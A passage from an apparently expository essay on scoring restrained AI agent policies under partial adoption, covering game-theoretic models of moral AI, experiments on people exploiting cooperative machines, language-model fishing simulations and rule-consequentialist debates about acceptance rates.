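Everybody earns more than the 1 point they had before, but selfish people gain most, because they collect 5 points from each moral AI they meet. A selfish person has no reason to adopt a moral AI. Conditional cooperators would be more willing to cooperate with its user, but the user would have to cooperate with everybody and would earn only 1.2 points.

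Ao and Wu then assume that preferences which earn more points become more common, but more slowly than people choose their AI agents. Selfish people earn more than conditional cooperators as long as anyone uses moral AI, so x falls and adoption falls with it. When x reaches 25%, only a tenth of the population uses moral AI. Those users earn 0.75 points on average, less than everyone earned before the technology arrived, and keep using it only because they value mutual cooperation for itself. When x reaches 1/6, nobody uses moral AI and everyone defects.

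Without moral AI, the population in this example would have stayed at 40% conditional cooperators, since both types earn the same when everyone defects. Introducing moral AI leads to a period of partial cooperation, but the share of conditional cooperators ends at about 17%. A universalized score would value moral AI at 3 points per person, the result if everyone used it, but the actual average is about 1.8 at the start and 1 at the end.

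Ao and Wu contrast their result with Dan Hendrycks's 2023 argument that AI systems without strong moral constraints may outcompete the rest because they keep profitable options open. In Ao and Wu's model, people want moral AI because it is constrained, but demand for it disappears because the cooperation it creates enriches people who have no use for it.

How much this should worry a designer depends mostly on the assumption about preferences. If people's preferences stayed fixed, the 28% who use moral AI in the example would keep using it indefinitely, exploited but better off than before. Their share falls to zero only if the population becomes more selfish in response to points earned, and the model provides no estimate of how long that would take. Human values also change for reasons that have little to do with payoffs in such encounters. The more immediately relevant result, which doesn't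 require the population to evolve, is that an agent that visibly cannot defect helps its user but helps selfish strangers more.

### Hiding the constraint, weakening it, or refusing to deal

Ao and Wu then relax the assumption that everyone can see which AI the other side uses, and suppose instead that each person sees it with probability ρ. A moral AI that nobody notices still constrains its user but doesn't lead anyone else to cooperate, so adopting one becomes less attractive. In the example, the cutoff rises from 1/6 to 1/(6ρ) if ρ is above one third. If people see the other side's AI 80% of the time, conditional cooperators stop adopting moral AI when their share falls to about 21% instead of 17%, and the erosion stops there. Better disclosure makes the commitment more useful, but it also lets the exploitation continue longer.

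A constraint that occasionally fails has the opposite effect and makes moral AI slightly more attractive. Suppose the moral AI leaves its user free to choose in 10% of encounters, and the other side knows the failure rate but not when a failure has happened. Conditional cooperators still cooperate when they see the label, while the user can sometimes defect. Adoption therefore lasts until the share of conditional cooperators falls to about 15.5%, though it still ends at zero in both variants.

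Letting people refuse an interaction has a larger effect. After seeing each other's AI, either person can decline to play, and then both get a fixed amount o, more than a victim of exploitation gets but less than each person gets from mutual cooperation. In one equilibrium of this game, everyone chooses moral AI and refuses to deal with anybody who has not. Selfish people also choose moral AI because with an unconstrained one they would find no partners and get only o. Everyone gets 3 points, nobody exploits anybody, and selection against conditional cooperators stops.

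Other equilibria remain. If o is 0.5 and more than a sixth of the population are conditional cooperators, the original outcome can persist even though everyone is free to refuse. In that outcome, one in six users of unconstrained AI is a conditional cooperator, so a conditional cooperator with a moral AI earns 1/6 × 6 = 1 on average from dealing with a user of unconstrained AI. She would get only 0.5 by refusing, so she accepts, and most of these users exploit her.

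Refusal can hurt conditional cooperators even where moral AI would otherwise have no users. If they make up 10% of the population, there is an equilibrium in which all of them use moral AI and turn away everyone else, while selfish people defect against one another. Conditional cooperators earn 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.75 points and selfish people earn 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95. The cooperators earn less, though no one exploits them, because they refuse 90% of their encounters and each refusal earns 0.5 points, compared with 1 for mutual defection.

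Ao and Wu prove that selfish people never earn less than conditional cooperators in any equilibrium of this game, so refusal can at best equalize their earnings. Their model does not determine which equilibrium a population reaches.

Impact penalties raise a further difficulty because side effects often spread through an environment that everyone uses. A trading agent can decline a deal, but a fishing boat cannot decline to share a lake with other boats, or a car to share the road. Unless somebody controls access to the environment, restrained agents cannot refuse to interact with others, which is the option that protects them in the model.

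### People facing cooperative machines

Experiments have found that people cooperate less with machines than with other people. They may be protecting themselves because they expect a machine to be selfish, or they may exploit it because they expect it to cooperate. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, designed experiments to distinguish these explanations.

Their Trust game does so most clearly. The first player can end the game with 30 points each, or let the second player choose between 70 points each and an outcome that gives her 100 and the first player nothing. She knows by then that the first player has taken a risk on her. Participants played once, for real money, with either another person or an AI agent. The researchers told them that the AI was being developed to reason similarly to humans, and it cooperated as often as human players had.

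They also used three games in which both players choose at the same time: the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. Chicken resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that the worst result for a player comes when both defect. In Stag Hunt, each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates too. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) later repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan, in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*. The share of participants who cooperated was as follows:

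| Game | Country | With a human | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust, second player | Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Japan | 41% | 42% |
| Chicken | United States | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | United States | 86% | 80% |

The American participants exploited the AI when doing so earned them more points, and they reported guilt about exploiting humans but not about exploiting the AI. Distrust does not explain this, since 83% of second players in the Trust game expected the AI to cooperate, compared with 79% who expected a human to. A wish to beat machines doesn't explain it either. In Stag Hunt, defecting against a cooperative partner leaves a player with more points than the partner but fewer than cooperation would have earned. People cooperated with the AI in that game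 almost as often as with humans, and the small difference was not statistically significant.

The effect is very large in the Trust game but smaller in the prisoner's dilemma, where the gap is 13 percentage points and the statistical evidence is weaker (p = 0.028, one-tailed). The Trust game is also closer to the situation of a universalized agent whose policy is public, because the person choosing knows that the other side has already cooperated.

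The Japanese results limit how far the findings generalize. Karpus and colleagues had registered a prediction that people in Japan would exploit AI agents too, but the data did not support it. Among participants who had an opportunity to exploit their partner or expected one, 61% cooperated with an AI and 69% with a human. That difference could be chance, but a modest effect is still possible. The gap between the two countries is better established. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States. The same restrained agent could therefore face different behaviour in different countries. The data also date from 2021 or earlier, before most people had talked to a chatbot.

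All of these games have two players, whereas many side effects come from larger groups. *The art of compensation* describes an experiment on a collective-risk dilemma, in which group members must together contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Three of the six members were AI agents of a kind that had avoided the loss in earlier trials. The mixed groups did no better than all-human groups, but their human members earned higher payoffs, as one would expect if people kept more for themselves and let the agents make up the difference.

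On the other hand, *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found little sign that people single out machines in groups. Participants interacted with a bot, labelled as either a human or an AI, that always cooperated, cooperated conditionally or never cooperated. When participants later played a prisoner's dilemma, the most common pattern was to expect cooperation and return it. Expecting cooperation and defecting anyway was relatively rare, at roughly 10 to 20%, and patterns were broadly similar under both labels. But the feedback was anonymous and covered the group as a whole, so participants could not identify and exploit a generous member. A restrained fishing boat would be protected in the same way if its group published only their total catch.

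Researchers most often use traffic as their example. *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, a press release about the 2021 experiments issued by LMU Munich, where several of the researchers were based, quotes the philosopher Ophelia Deroy. She warns that if nobody lets self-driving cars into traffic, they would "create their own traffic jams on the side". Her prediction is based on laboratory games, not on observations of drivers.

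The payoffs in Chicken suggest why the prediction could come true. If both players yield, each gets 70 points, while a player who pushes ahead of one who yields gets 100. If neither yields, both get nothing. The risk of getting nothing deters people from pushing ahead, but a car that everyone knows will always brake removes that risk. Real drivers may also worry about fines, cameras or passengers, which the game leaves out.

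Knowing that a partner is a machine can lower cooperation even if the machine behaves well. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, reports a 2019 experiment in which a bot elicited less cooperation when its identity was disclosed. In Ao and Wu's model, by contrast, people cooperate more when they can see a moral AI. The label in the model guarantees how the agent will behave, which the label "bot" does not. A rule that requires agents to disclose only that they are machines might therefore leave restrained agents exposed without the benefit of greater cooperation.

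### When the machine can retaliate

In a more recent experiment, people showed no such reluctance towards machines once they could talk to them. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a laboratory, most of them against OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, so it lasted five rounds on average. People cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds when they could not communicate, 84% when they could chat with it once before the game, and 85% when they could chat before every round. With the same chances to talk, people cooperated about 8 percentage points less with another person, although that gap was of borderline statistical significance and faded in the later games.

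The experiment did not include pairs of people who played without talking, so it cannot show whether people would have treated a silent machine worse than a silent human.

GPT-5.2 also did not hold back unconditionally. It usually opened by cooperating and rarely defected first, but it retaliated when its partner defected, and for longer than people did. Its behaviour fits tit-for-tat best, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. The payoffs show how much this matters. Two cooperators earned 30 points each per round and two defectors 17, while someone who defected against a cooperator earned 37. Over five rounds, a player could expect the following totals:

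- cooperating throughout with either kind of partner: 5 × 30 = 150
- defecting throughout against tit-for-tat: 37 + 4 × 17 = 105
- defecting throughout against a partner that always cooperates: 5 × 37 = 185

Exploitation loses 45 points against a partner that responds to what others do and gains 35 against one that keeps to a limit regardless. A universalized score cannot distinguish between these two policies, because nobody defects if everyone follows either one. The high cooperation that Anwar and Georgalos observed is therefore encouraging for responsive agents, but it provides little evidence about agents that keep to a limit unconditionally.

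When cooperation did break down, the human was almost always the first to defect. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* reports that experiments published in 2025 found that rewards and punishments can reduce people's bias against partners they believe are machines.

### Mixed populations of language-model agents

Researchers can use simulations to mix agents with different dispositions in one population and see which survive. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) placed eight language-model agents in a simulated hunter-gatherer society where they could gather plants, hunt, share food, rob, fight and reproduce. They instructed two agents to help everyone, two to help only those with similar moral concern for others, two to help only relatives and two to care only about themselves. Offspring inherited their parents' disposition.

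When food was plentiful and agents could see each other's dispositions, the family-minded agents did best. They still had members at the end of six runs out of eight, compared with four for the agents that helped everyone. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to free-riding, in which the family-minded agents benefited from the universal helpers' early generosity and spent the surplus on their own children. When agents could not see dispositions, the universal helpers survived in all four runs. This is consistent with Ao and Wu's finding that a less visible commitment attracts less exploitation, but Zhou and colleagues explain it differently. They suggest that conditional helpers sometimes mistook allies for selfish agents, while universal helpers did not have to make such judgments and quickly gained a good reputation.

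Selfish agents survived in only four of the twenty runs across all settings, whereas in Ao and Wu's model they never do worse than anyone else. This is probably partly because agents in the simulation remembered one another and could choose whom to hunt with, so selfishness had a disadvantage that it lacks in a single encounter with a stranger. The agents that successfully exploited others cooperated within their own circle. A comparable case among commercial AI agents would be a company's fleet whose members cooperate with each other and free-ride on everyone else.

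This evidence is thin, with only four to eight runs per setting. The discussion in *Why Are We Moral?* also describes universal helpers as leading when communication was limited, but they survived in two of those four runs, while conditional helpers survived in three.

The shared-resource simulations in *Cooperate or Collapse* come closer to an impact penalty, because the agents can damage something they all use. These simulations include the fishing lake described earlier. Besides testing the universalizing sentence, the researchers tested how a greedy newcomer affects a cooperative group.

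In that experiment, four agents running on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, managed the resource for three months. A fifth then joined with instructions to maximize its own profit and no knowledge of the first three months. The share of runs in which the resource lasted the full 12 months fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. There were 15 runs, five in each of three scenarios, so this is a fall from eight runs to five, and the survival rate alone is weak evidence. Other measures moved further. The average agent's total gain fell from 66.0 units to 34.8, and an index of equality on which 100 means equal shares fell from 94.4 to 71.7.

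The researchers told the newcomer to be greedy, so the experiment shows how one greedy agent affects a restrained group, not whether restraint makes others greedier. In one run where the resource survived, the newcomer took a large amount at first, then cut back after talking with the others. Conversation also seems to have protected cooperation in runs without a newcomer, where agents that could not talk overused the resource by 22% more. None of the agents in the newcomer runs had received the universalizing sentence.

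Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated part of this work in the fishery and confirmed that the sentence helps weaker models. Without it, five agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, emptied the lake in the first month, but they lasted all 12 months with it. GPT-4o agents lasted 12 months either way, but the sentence raised their average total catch from 71 tons to 116, out of a possible 120. They had been holding back more than they needed to, and the sentence included the amount they could safely take. This strengthens the suspicion that some of the sentence's effect comes from that number, not from the thought of everyone doing the same.

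Curvo and colleagues also mixed models in the same group, again without the universalizing sentence. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo each sustained the lake when the same model controlled all five boats.

| Group of five | Average survival in months (maximum 12) | Share of runs lasting 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 100% |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 | about a third |
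| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 0% |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 | 0% |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 | 0% |

With DeepSeek-V3, the outcome goes from complete success to immediate failure as the number of careful agents drops from four to two. This change is steep, like the jump in the corridor example, and would not show up in a score measured only at full adoption.

However, the careless agents were not exploiting the careful ones. Agents make their first catch before they can talk, and GPT-4o-mini overfishes on that catch even when all the other agents are copies of it. In the groups with four careful agents, it cut back once the others had proposed a limit. These runs therefore measure the effect of some agents failing to comply, rather than how those agents respond when they learn that others will hold back.

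The outcome also depends on more than the share of careful agents. Four out of five were careful in both the first group and the last, yet one group lasted the full year and the other under four months. The difference may come from how careful agents respond after a mistake. If the newcomer to restraint takes 20 tons in the first month and the others take 10 each, the lake recovers only to 80 tons. If all five then agree on 10 tons each, the stock falls to 60 and then 20, and the lake is empty in the fourth month. That is close to the average of 3.7 months with GPT-4-turbo. The DeepSeek-V3 agents, by contrast, reduced their usual catch when the lake had to recover. A designer who draws a harm curve therefore has to specify how many followers there are and how they respond to a damaged lake.

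Neither *Cooperate or Collapse* nor its replication gave the universalizing sentence to only some agents, the comparison that would bear most directly on partial compliance. GPT-4o-mini would suit such a test, because its groups fail at once when no agent has the sentence and last the year when all five do. Researchers could give the sentence to one, two, three or four agents and record how long the lake survives, then repeat the runs after telling the agents without it that the others will keep to the limit whatever happens. If those agents then caught more fish, the increase would measure exploitation separately from ordinary non-compliance.

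## Scoring a policy at a fixed or average adoption share

A designer who expects some agents to ignore a policy can score it at an adoption share below 100%. Rule consequentialists have argued since 2000 about which share to use, and three of their answers can be applied to impact penalties.

Brad Hooker judges a code of rules by its consequences when 90% of people accept it. The penalty that matches this fixed-rate test is

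λ · H(π, 0.9)

Michael Ridge judges a code by its average consequences over every level of acceptance from 0% to 100%. His variable-rate test gives

λ · ∫₀¹ H(π, a) da

Holly Smith, in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules* (2010), describes an optimum-rate test, which judges each code at whatever level of acceptance is best for that code. The penalty is then

λ · minₐ H(π, a)

All three philosophers compare overall value, including the burden of teaching the rules, while these penalties include only harm. The philosophers also consider how many people accept the rules, whereas a measures compliance, so 90% acceptance may correspond to a value of a below 0.9.

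Three policies with invented harm curves show how much the tests' results can differ. Policy A does no harm if everyone follows it, but each non-follower adds some harm. Policy B does the same harm regardless of how many follow it. Policy C is nearly harmless when it is rare and very harmful once it is common, like the large trawlers in Fishing.

| | A: 8(1 − a) | B: 3 | C: 1 + 11a² | Least harm |
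|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full adoption | 0 | 3 | 12 | A |
| 90% adoption | 0.8 | 3 | 9.91 | A |
| Average over all shares | 4 | 3 | 4.67 | B |
| Each policy at its best share | 0 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 20% adoption | 6.4 | 3 | 1.44 | C |

If only 20% of agents follow the policy, A does more than four times as much harm as C, yet A scores best on three of the four tests. C does the least harm below about 43% adoption, B between 43% and 62.5%, and A above that.

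The curves start at different heights even though nobody follows any of the policies at a = 0. The example therefore assumes that outsiders know which policy the designer has announced and react to it.

### Stopping at 90%

Hooker followed an earlier rule consequentialist, Richard Brandt, in choosing 90%, and defends the figure as a compromise. He wants it close enough to 100% to preserve the idea that moral rules are for the whole of society, but far enough below to bring out the problems of partial compliance, which he thinks a moral theory should not treat as incidental.

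Two policies that tie under the universalized penalty can score differently if even a few agents don't follow them, as with the two lifejacket rules in Boat. If nine of the ten onlookers follow the rule and the tenth does nothing, one person dies under "throw one" and nobody dies under "keep throwing".

The 90% test also reverses the conclusion about the prisoner's dilemma that Hill, Brown and Paarporn used as an example. At 90% cooperation, average welfare is 19.28, lower than the 20 under universal defection, so a designer using this test would reject a policy of unconditional cooperation.

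Ridge objects that any such test faces a dilemma. If it assumes everyone accepts the rules, it is utopian, because it gives no guidance about people who don't. If it assumes some lower figure, the figure is arbitrary, and Ridge thinks nothing so important to morality should be arbitrary. Hooker and Fletcher admit that the two reasons do not single out 90%, but reply that the charge of arbitrariness has little force unless the resulting rules are implausible.

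Whether the exact figure matters depends on where the harm curves cross. Among A, B and C, the same policy wins at every share above 62.5%, so using 88%, 90% or 95% gives the same result. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation breaks even at about 94%, so a designer who used 95% would adopt the policy that a designer who used 90% would reject.

Scoring a policy at a single share below 100% can also miss a sudden jump in harm at a lower share. Hooker discusses factories that can dump their waste in a river or pay to dispose of it elsewhere, and Smith develops the case. Suppose the river stays healthy as long as 80% of the factories keep their waste out. It is then healthy at 90% compliance, so scoring at 90% gives no more reason to prepare for a polluted river than scoring at 100% does. Smith suggests Hooker could respond that some public goods need more than 90% of people to contribute, so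 the best code for 90% acceptance would need a rule for when too few do. If that rule is general enough, it would also cover goods with lower thresholds.

Ridge's own example of a rule that fails at lower shares is a ban on moral proselytizing. In a society where 90% of people accept good rules, preaching to the rest seems arrogant, so the best code for that society would forbid it. But if only 60% accept them, preaching might be a necessary evil and even a duty. Hooker and Fletcher answer that the code need not mention proselytizing, because it already includes rules to do good for others, up to some limit of self-sacrifice, and to prevent disasters. If preaching would do more good than anything else a person could do within that limit, those rules require it. They apply with more force as the need grows, so they also suit societies with other levels of acceptance.

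This reply helps a designer only if an AI agent learns something equally general. Training at 90% adoption exposes the agent to non-followers, which training at 100% does not. But an agent that has learned to make up for one careless robot in ten may do badly when eight in ten are careless.

### Averaging over every share

Ridge averages a policy's results across all adoption shares instead of choosing one. In Boat, the average number of deaths is 5 under "throw one" and about 0.9 under "keep throwing", which fails only if nobody follows it. In the prisoner's dilemma, average welfare across all shares of cooperators is 17.5, below the 20 from universal defection.

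Derek Parfit proposed a stricter test, under which people should follow the rules that do best at every level of acceptance. Ridge (2009), in *Climb Every Mountain?*, argues that the variable-rate test shares the key insight of Parfit's version but avoids a fatal objection to it. Parfit's test gives no answer in the example, because A, B and C are each best at only some levels.

Hooker and Fletcher raise three objections to averaging. One is that an unusual result at a single share can dominate the average. In their illustration, one code is worth 100 at acceptance rates of 1%, 50% and 100%. A second code is worth −10 at the two lower rates and 323 at 100%. The second code scores higher, with an average of 101, despite being much worse at two of the three rates. This result would be especially strange if 100% acceptance were impossible.

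The objection is weaker when the average includes more shares. If it includes every whole percentage from 0 to 100, the value at full acceptance would have to exceed 11,100 to have the same effect. But a moderate benefit or harm over a wide range of shares can still change which policy has the better average. C is worse than A on average because of its effects at high adoption, even if the designer is confident that adoption will stay low.

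They also object on practical grounds that comparing three codes at every whole percentage takes over 300 calculations, and using tenths of a percentage point takes about 3,000. This is a serious burden for a person deciding what to do, but not for a computer running a simulation. A designer's difficulty is predicting each point on the curve accurately, because the average includes populations that nobody has observed.

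Their third objection is that averaging would make morality too demanding. Since Ridge's code has to do well at every level of acceptance, it would probably contain different instructions for different levels. People might have to help strangers a little when almost everyone accepts the rules, but make enormous sacrifices when almost nobody does. Hooker and Fletcher find this implausible and prefer a single, capped duty to help. On the lake, a comparable policy would have agents catch less and less as fewer boats followed it. An impact penalty already has a limit of sorts, set by λ.

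Averaging also involves arbitrary choices. Kevin Tobia, in *Rule Consequentialism and the Problem of Partial Acceptance* (2013), asks why Ridge uses the mean and not, say, the median. Policy A has a lower mean harm than C (4 against 4.67), but C has a lower median (3.75 against 4). If policy B were unavailable, a designer would therefore choose A using the mean and C using the median.

Tobia mainly objects that a plain average treats all shares as equally likely. Even if a designer has good evidence that adoption will be near 20%, the average gives 20% no more weight than 98%. Tobia proposes weighting each share by its probability.

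### Each policy at its best share

Smith starts from the practical decision one generation faces in choosing a code to teach the next. Its teaching methods can affect how many people accept the code. Harsher methods may persuade more people, but they also reduce welfare more. The value of a code will therefore often rise with acceptance up to a point, then fall as persuading the remaining people does more harm than good.

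The best code at full acceptance may then be the wrong one to teach. In Smith's illustration, code E does better than code F if everyone accepts them. But F does better at about 75% acceptance, its best level, than E does at any level. Smith concludes that the teachers should choose F and aim for 75%. They have no reason to compare the codes at 90%, or to average over levels they are not trying to reach.

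The harm curve leaves out these teaching costs. For a policy such as A, whose harm falls steadily as more agents follow it, the best share is always 100%, so the optimum-rate penalty equals the universalized one. In Boat, the optimum-rate penalty does not break the tie between the two lifejacket rules. A designer who wants Smith's version has to add the cost of getting other developers and users to adopt the policy.

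Policies that do more harm as they spread create the opposite problem, because their best share is zero. C's penalty is then based on 1 unit of harm, the level when nobody follows it. If A were unavailable, C would beat B, with 1 unit of harm against 3, even if the designer planned to install C in every agent, which would cause 12 units.

For Smith, the share is partly a choice, and the test makes most sense where somebody can control the share. In the earlier lake example, a fishing authority could license one boat in five to take 42 tons a month while the others took 2 each, which is the best share for that policy. But a company that releases a restrained agent can't decide how many of its competitors will do the same. Tobia notes that a code whose value has a high peak between about 55% and 65% acceptance wins under Smith's test even if another code is better almost everywhere else. The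 test doesn't account for how likely acceptance is to fall within that range.

The philosopher Liam Murphy makes a related objection to treating morality as hypothetical legislation. Real legislators can judge a law by its effects under high compliance because enforcement helps produce that compliance. A moral theorist can't enforce anything, so has no reason to assume any particular level of compliance. Similarly, a regulator that requires a penalty in every AI agent on a market may reasonably score it at 90% adoption, but a single developer usually can't make others adopt it.

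### What the remaining agents do

Every test that includes a share below 100% needs a prediction about what agents that don't follow the policy will do. Smith thinks this is one of two fatal problems for rule utilitarianism. A person who rejects a rule that debtors must repay their debts might repay late, repay only part of the money, or kill the creditor. Another might reject it in favour of repaying double. We cannot infer from 60% acceptance which of these the other 40% will do.

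Smith shows that the ranking of codes can depend on which reasonable assumption we make about rejecters. In her example, one person accepts the code and the other rejects it. Code 1 prescribes an act worth 100, while code 2 prescribes an act worth 90 that is also in the agent's own interest. Conventional morality prescribes an act worth 10. A rejecter who visibly breaks the code suffers disapproval and guilt worth −30. A rejecter who does what the code prescribes, but for selfish reasons, feels only guilt, worth −5.

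| What the rejecter does | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts out of self-interest | 100 + 90 − 30 = 160 | 90 + 90 − 5 = 175 |
| Follows conventional morality | 100 + 10 − 30 = 80 | 90 + 10 − 30 = 70 |

Code 2 is better when the rejecters are selfish, and code 1 is better when they are conventional. Without the disapproval and guilt, the rejecter's act would add the same amount to both codes' scores and could not change which code is better.

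When agents share an environment, the ranking of policies can also depend on how non-followers behave. At 90% adoption, policy A results in 0.8 units of harm, all caused by the remaining 10%. Suppose those agents are merely careless. If they instead attacked the followers, and each did five times as much harm, the total would be 4 units. Policy B would then be better if it protected its followers well enough to keep its total at 3.

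On the lake, the safe limit for four restrained boats is (50 − n)/4 tons each, where n is the fifth boat's catch. That gives 12 tons if the fifth boat takes 2, 7.5 if it takes 20, and 5 if it takes 30. The adoption share is 80% in all three cases. Five boats can't have an adoption share of 90%, so a designer who wants to use Hooker's figure has to imagine a larger fleet.

It also matters which agents reject the policy. Podgorski gives the example of a rule that the wealthiest 10% must donate half their income. If 90% of people accept it, the result depends heavily on whether the other 10% are the richest people or the poorest. Hooker and Fletcher partly address this by specifying acceptance by 90% of each socio-economic group in each society.

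AI agents are unlikely to be spread so evenly, because a company usually installs the same policy in its whole fleet. Suppose ten warehouses have ten robots each, and two large shelves are enough to block a warehouse's corridor. Adoption is 90% whether one robot in each warehouse ignores the policy or one warehouse buys all ten of its robots from a supplier that ignores it. In the first case, each warehouse has only one robot carrying a large shelf, so every corridor stays open. In the second, the corridor in the warehouse that bought those ten robots is blocked.

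In a mixed population, the remaining agents may include both people and rival systems, and designers have different evidence about each. Experiments by Karpus and colleagues suggest that how readily people exploit a cooperative machine depends on the game and the country. A rival company's agents may all behave the same way, so a wrong prediction about one would be wrong about all of them.

Shang Long Yeo's reply to Smith, also titled *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*, argues that uncertainty about rejecters is no different from other uncertainty. The evaluator can list the ways people might reject a code, estimate the probability of each, and calculate the expected value. Experiments can supply the estimates. If there is no evidence at all, the evaluator can compare worst cases instead.

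If we apply Yeo's method to the attackers, A's expected harm at 90% adoption is 0.8 + 3.2p, where p is the probability that the remaining 10% will attack. A is better than B as long as p is below about 69%. Smith's problem then becomes estimating p, which is more manageable but still difficult because p may depend on the policy. Agents that would only be careless around others who defend themselves well may attack those who never fight back, so the designer needs to estimate p separately for each policy.

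Smith's other objection applies even when everyone complies. To cope with partial compliance, rule utilitarians often include in their codes rules that depend on what others do. Suppose three factories share a river that can absorb the waste of one but not of two. Each factory can discharge its waste or burn it at some expense. A code might require each owner to burn if exactly one of the others is discharging, and to discharge otherwise.

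Two outcomes are consistent with full compliance. If all three discharge, each is following the code, because the other two already pollute the river. If one discharges and two burn, each is again following the code, and the river stays healthy. So the code has no single value at full adoption, and the same problem arises at any lower share where several followers use the same river. Smith adds that a rule such as "do whatever is best in your circumstances" also has this problem, even though it doesn't refer to other people.

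Yeo again proposes weighting the outcomes by their probability, and notes that laws raise the same problem. If a law requires at least one parent to take ten days of leave, either parent or both can take it, but nobody concludes that the law is impossible to evaluate. Without evidence, though, the probabilities depend on how one counts the outcomes. The river code allows one bad pattern and three good ones, since any of the three factories could be the one that discharges. If a polluted river counts as 10 units of harm (an invented figure), the expected harm is 5 if the bad and good outcomes are equally likely, but 2.5 if all four patterns are equally likely. Yeo suggests asking people to follow the code in an experiment and recording what happens. A designer could do the same with agents in a simulation, although the frequencies might not hold once people and rival systems join in.

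### Gremlins and landmines

Some philosophers reject all these tests because they make the right action depend on situations that will never occur. Gideon Rosen, in *Might Kantian Contractualism Be the Supreme Principle of Morality?* (2009), imagines a gremlin that will wreak havoc if everyone agrees on a moral code, unless that code is the one held by the Roman aristocracy under Caligula. People never do agree, so the gremlin never acts. A full-acceptance test would still permit people to beat their slaves, because the Roman code would have the best consequences if everyone accepted it.

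In a related case called Gremlin, a gremlin produces vast happiness if everyone accepts a rule to do a jumping jack at noon. If anyone does a jumping jack while some people do not accept the rule, everyone gets a mild headache. Most people do not accept it. A test that scores the rule at full acceptance still requires you to do the jumping jack, even though this only gives everyone a headache.

Podgorski extends the objection to lower shares with imaginary "utility landmines", which release an enormous benefit (a goodmine) or an enormous harm (a badmine) when a particular condition holds. A goodmine triggered at 90% acceptance instead of 100% defeats Hooker's test. Smith's test also fails, because a large enough goodmine at any share makes that share the best one.

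Averaging gives little weight to a gremlin that acts only at full adoption, unless its effect is enormous, because full adoption is just one of 1,001 possible shares in a population of a thousand agents. But Podgorski also considers a goodmine that goes off at any acceptance level above 80%. Suppose it provides a benefit of 1,000, while the policy does 50 units of harm at every lower share. The average harm is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −160, far better than B's 3. A designer who chose the policy on that basis would cause 50 units of harm if the actual share were 20%.

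An impact penalty could exclude goodmines by treating negative harm as zero, as relative reachability does with negative losses. But averaging could still hide a bad result at the actual share. Suppose a policy D causes 100 units of harm when adoption is between 19% and 21%, and none at any other share. Its average harm is 2, so it beats A, B and C under the variable-rate test. Its harm is also zero at 90%, at 100% and at its best share. D would therefore do well on every test even if actual adoption were 20%, where it causes 100 units of harm.

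One possible reply is to judge rules only in normal worlds, which contain no such devices. Podgorski, who says this reply resembles one credited to Parfit, considers it ad hoc because landmines only exaggerate something that ordinary actions do. *Maxim and Principle Contractualism* describes the general form without any devices, as an action that produces great good if at least x percent of people perform it but is counterproductive if fewer do. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma has this form, with x at about 94.

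Caleb Perl, in *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism*, defends rule consequentialism against only part of this attack. Perl thinks objections about gremlins that act are question-begging, but accepts the force of those about gremlins that never act. The defence therefore helps theories that judge the patterns of behaviour people really follow, but not a test that uses points on the harm curve that the population will never reach.

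An impact penalty is a practical tool, not a definition of right action, so a designer needs a test that works for real harm curves, not one that survives every imaginable device. But Brown's theorem about altruistic drivers suggests that real harm curves may also have features that these tests miss. When delays rise linearly with traffic, the theorem limits total delay to 1.1 times its all-selfish level if 90% of drivers are altruists, and this limit averages 1.25 over all shares of altruists. If half the drivers are altruists, however, the limit is 1.5, and total delay reaches that limit on some networks.

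## Imagining that some others switch to one's policy

Hooker, Ridge and Smith each choose an adoption share without considering what the other agents do now. Economists have a way of scoring a policy in which they start from the other agents' actual behaviour and then imagine that some of those agents switch to the policy.

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe a person who cares partly about her own payoff and partly about the payoff she would get if others acted as she does. Suppose she plays strategy x, the other player plays y, and π(x, y) is her payoff (so π here means a payoff, not a policy). She chooses the x that maximizes

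(1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

The first term is her payoff against the other player's actual strategy, and the second is what her payoff would be if the other player switched to hers. The weight κ, which Alger and Weibull call the degree of morality, runs from 0 to 1. At κ = 0 she is purely selfish, and at κ = 1 she ignores what the other player does and picks the strategy that would be best if both used it, much as an agent with a universalized penalty would. In a larger group, she imagines that each of the others independently switches to her strategy with probability κ, and calculates her expected payoff.

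Fosgerau and Weibull (2026), in *Moral Consumers and the Environment*, stress that κ is a preference rather than a prediction. A person with a positive κ may know that nobody will imitate her. Her choices can still look like those of someone engaged in magical thinking, the false belief that her own action changes what others do, as *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) points out. A person with the false belief should drop it after seeing that nobody copies her, but the same evidence gives a person with κ = 0.4 no reason to change κ. For a designer, κ is therefore a setting like λ, and forecasts of what others will do belong in y.

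### A prisoner's dilemma at κ = 0.4

Take Ao and Wu's payoffs again: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when a defector meets a cooperator. If the other player is certain to defect, the two choices are worth

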